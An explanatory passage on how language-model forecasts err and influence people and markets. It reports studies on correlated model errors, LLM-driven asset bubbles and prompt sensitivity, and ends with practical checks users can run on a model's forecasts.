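However, the correlation overstates how often the models make the same mistake. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. Suppose many events each have a 60% chance, and one model always forecasts 55% while another always forecasts 65%. The first model is too low and the second too high, yet both errors are negative when the event happens and positive when it doesn't, so the correlation is 1. Even excellent forecasters couldn't have independent errors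 on yes-or-no questions, so the 67% is unattainable.

All three models leaned towards "yes", which is better evidence of shared mistakes. The two AI systems that gave similar answers about respiratory infections may also share a mistake, particularly if they use similar models and read the same web pages, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

A model's errors do more harm when many organisations rely on it. If 100 shops each misjudge their orders by 12 units in random directions, their total order will typically be wrong by about 120 units. If a model leads them all to order 12 too many after the same good month, they will order 1,200 too many in total, and their supplier may expand to meet demand that doesn't exist.

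Spiro also tested whether models had already distorted human forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. From the start of that month to the following February, the crowd's forecasts tended to move towards those the models later gave. But the models' forecasts also tended to be in the direction of the truth, and the crowd would have moved that way as news came in. After accounting for this, a 50-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only about one point towards the models, which could easily be chance.

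This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size and ChatGPT was only about two months old at the time. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so its members had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A manager with no forecasting record might defer to a model much more.

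Models may also confirm mistakes that their users make. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, Spiro found that the crowd's and the models' forecasts tended to be too high on the same subjects. On technology questions, both were 25 points too high. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

### When forecasts move prices

A sales forecast has little effect on what customers buy. In financial markets, though, traders act on forecasts and so change the price, which means that an extrapolated forecast can partly come true. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this by repeating a 2008 experiment with language models in place of people. Six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more for smaller errors. The price in each period was

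price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The dividends justify a price of 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price will be about 98, so even a forecast far above 60 is nearly right.

When people took part, bubbles formed in five of the six markets. Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of the same model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

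| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble every time | o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think |
| Bubble in 40% of markets | Qwen3-32B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini |

Reasoning didn't always help. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with reasoning switched on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable models are the most likely to produce bubbles, because they are skilled enough to project an accelerating rise but not to work out that the asset is worth 60.

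A model's behaviour also depended on the other participants. When six different models shared a market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models had produced bubbles on their own. In another test, a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash joined a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. This was sensible, because a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 500. Gemini 3 Flash earned about 38% more than the Qwen models in its market, but bubbles formed and burst faster when it was present. GPT-5 Mini earned less than its rivals, and the bubbles in its market developed more slowly.

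A model that extrapolates in such a market isn't necessarily biased, but its forecast of the next price is weak evidence of what the asset is worth. An investor deciding whether to hold the asset for ten years should ask about the dividends instead.

The experiment is much simpler than a real market, where news arrives constantly and traders can look things up. Several of the more advanced models recognised the original study or knew its main result, which may have helped some of them find the right price. The models are also older than the best current ones, so the table is a poor guide to how today's models would trade.

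### How a user's goals and opinions affect the answer

Users often tell a model what they hope or expect. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether such remarks make forecasts contradict one another. They gave gpt-oss-120b 60 days of returns for a share and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one case, the model gave 40% to a small loss, 38% to a small gain and 82% to either one, although the first two add up to 78%. A bettor could profit from this whatever happened, and they measured the inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit.

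They then added one irrelevant sentence to the prompt. Contradictions increased most when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt "really optimistic". Contradictions also increased when the user mentioned being scared, having savings invested in the company or having a phone battery at 70%. Adding a news headline about the company had a large effect too, though a headline can contain relevant information.

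Irrelevant details raised the measure of inconsistency up to tenfold, but from a very low level. Without them, moving each forecast by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made the whole set consistent. The measure can also miss a harmful shift. If a user's optimism raised the forecasts for gains and lowered those for losses by equal amounts, their total would not change.

Telling a model what its answer is for can also change the answer. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o mini score how positive the transcripts of companies' calls with investors were. One version of the prompt added a sentence saying that the score would be used to predict share returns. Each month, the researchers compared the returns of the highest-scoring fifth of companies with those of the lowest-scoring fifth.

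| Months covered | Monthly gap in returns, purpose not stated | Monthly gap in returns, purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's training data ended | 1.07 points | 1.55 points |
| After they ended | 2.24 points | 2.27 points |

Stating the purpose seemed to help only in months that the training data covered, so the model was probably drawing on what it had learned about how those shares performed. In a second test, forecasts based on scores from the prompt that stated the purpose became less accurate than forecasts based on the other scores after the training data ended. An investor who tried both prompts on old data would choose the one that states the purpose and gain nothing from it in real use.

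Neither study measured extrapolation. A manager who writes "sales are really taking off, how much should we order?" might get a higher forecast than one who enters only the figures. Managers can check by trying both prompts, and until they do, leaving hopes and opinions out is safer.

### Checks a user can run

The simplest precaution is for users to write down their own forecast before asking the model. This gives them a view the model hasn't influenced and a record to compare with the model's later. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable for the thinking it requires as well as for the number, and that people who hand over the whole task lose the benefit of that thinking.

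The user should also compare the model's past forecasts with two simple baselines, the latest value and the long-run average. One baseline isn't enough, since the model in the sales example comfortably beats the latest value but loses to the average. For share returns, the natural baseline is the average past return. For events with a prediction market, it is the market price. Dominus found that hardly any forecasters on ForecastBench could beat the market price.

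Changing the length of the history can reveal a bias before any outcomes are known. A user can give the model the last 12 months of sales, then the last 24, then 60. If the older months look much like the recent ones, the forecast shouldn't change much. If the forecast drops from 118 to 107 when the history doubles, the first one probably relied too heavily on the latest month. GPT-4o's share rankings depended on the length of the history.

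A user can also test how labels affect a forecast by replacing "monthly sales of umbrellas" with "series A", removing the dates and asking again. If this doesn't change the forecast for any kind of series, the model is probably not using information about how each kind behaves. If forecasts of past months are much more accurate with the labels, the model may have memorized the outcomes, and its accuracy on those months is a poor guide to how well it will forecast future ones.

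The most direct check for extrapolation uses past errors. With a spreadsheet, the user fits a line:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (latest value − average)

A negative b is a sign of extrapolation bias. In the sales example, b is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The line can also be used to correct the forecast. After a month with sales of 130, the correction is −0.4 × 30 = −12, which lowers the forecast from 118 to the correct 106.

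If sales have been growing for years, their average is a poor baseline, and the user can replace the distance from the average with the latest change in sales. This test is less sensitive, because some rises only bring sales back to normal after a bad month. In the sales example, b would be only −0.2, and the user would need about 130 months of forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, compared with about 47 months using the distance from the average.

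Few firms have used the same model for four years. A firm that sells many products can combine their forecast records, though related products add less information. It should use only forecasts saved before the outcomes were known. When the developer replaces the model, the firm should start a new record because the new model may not have the same bias.
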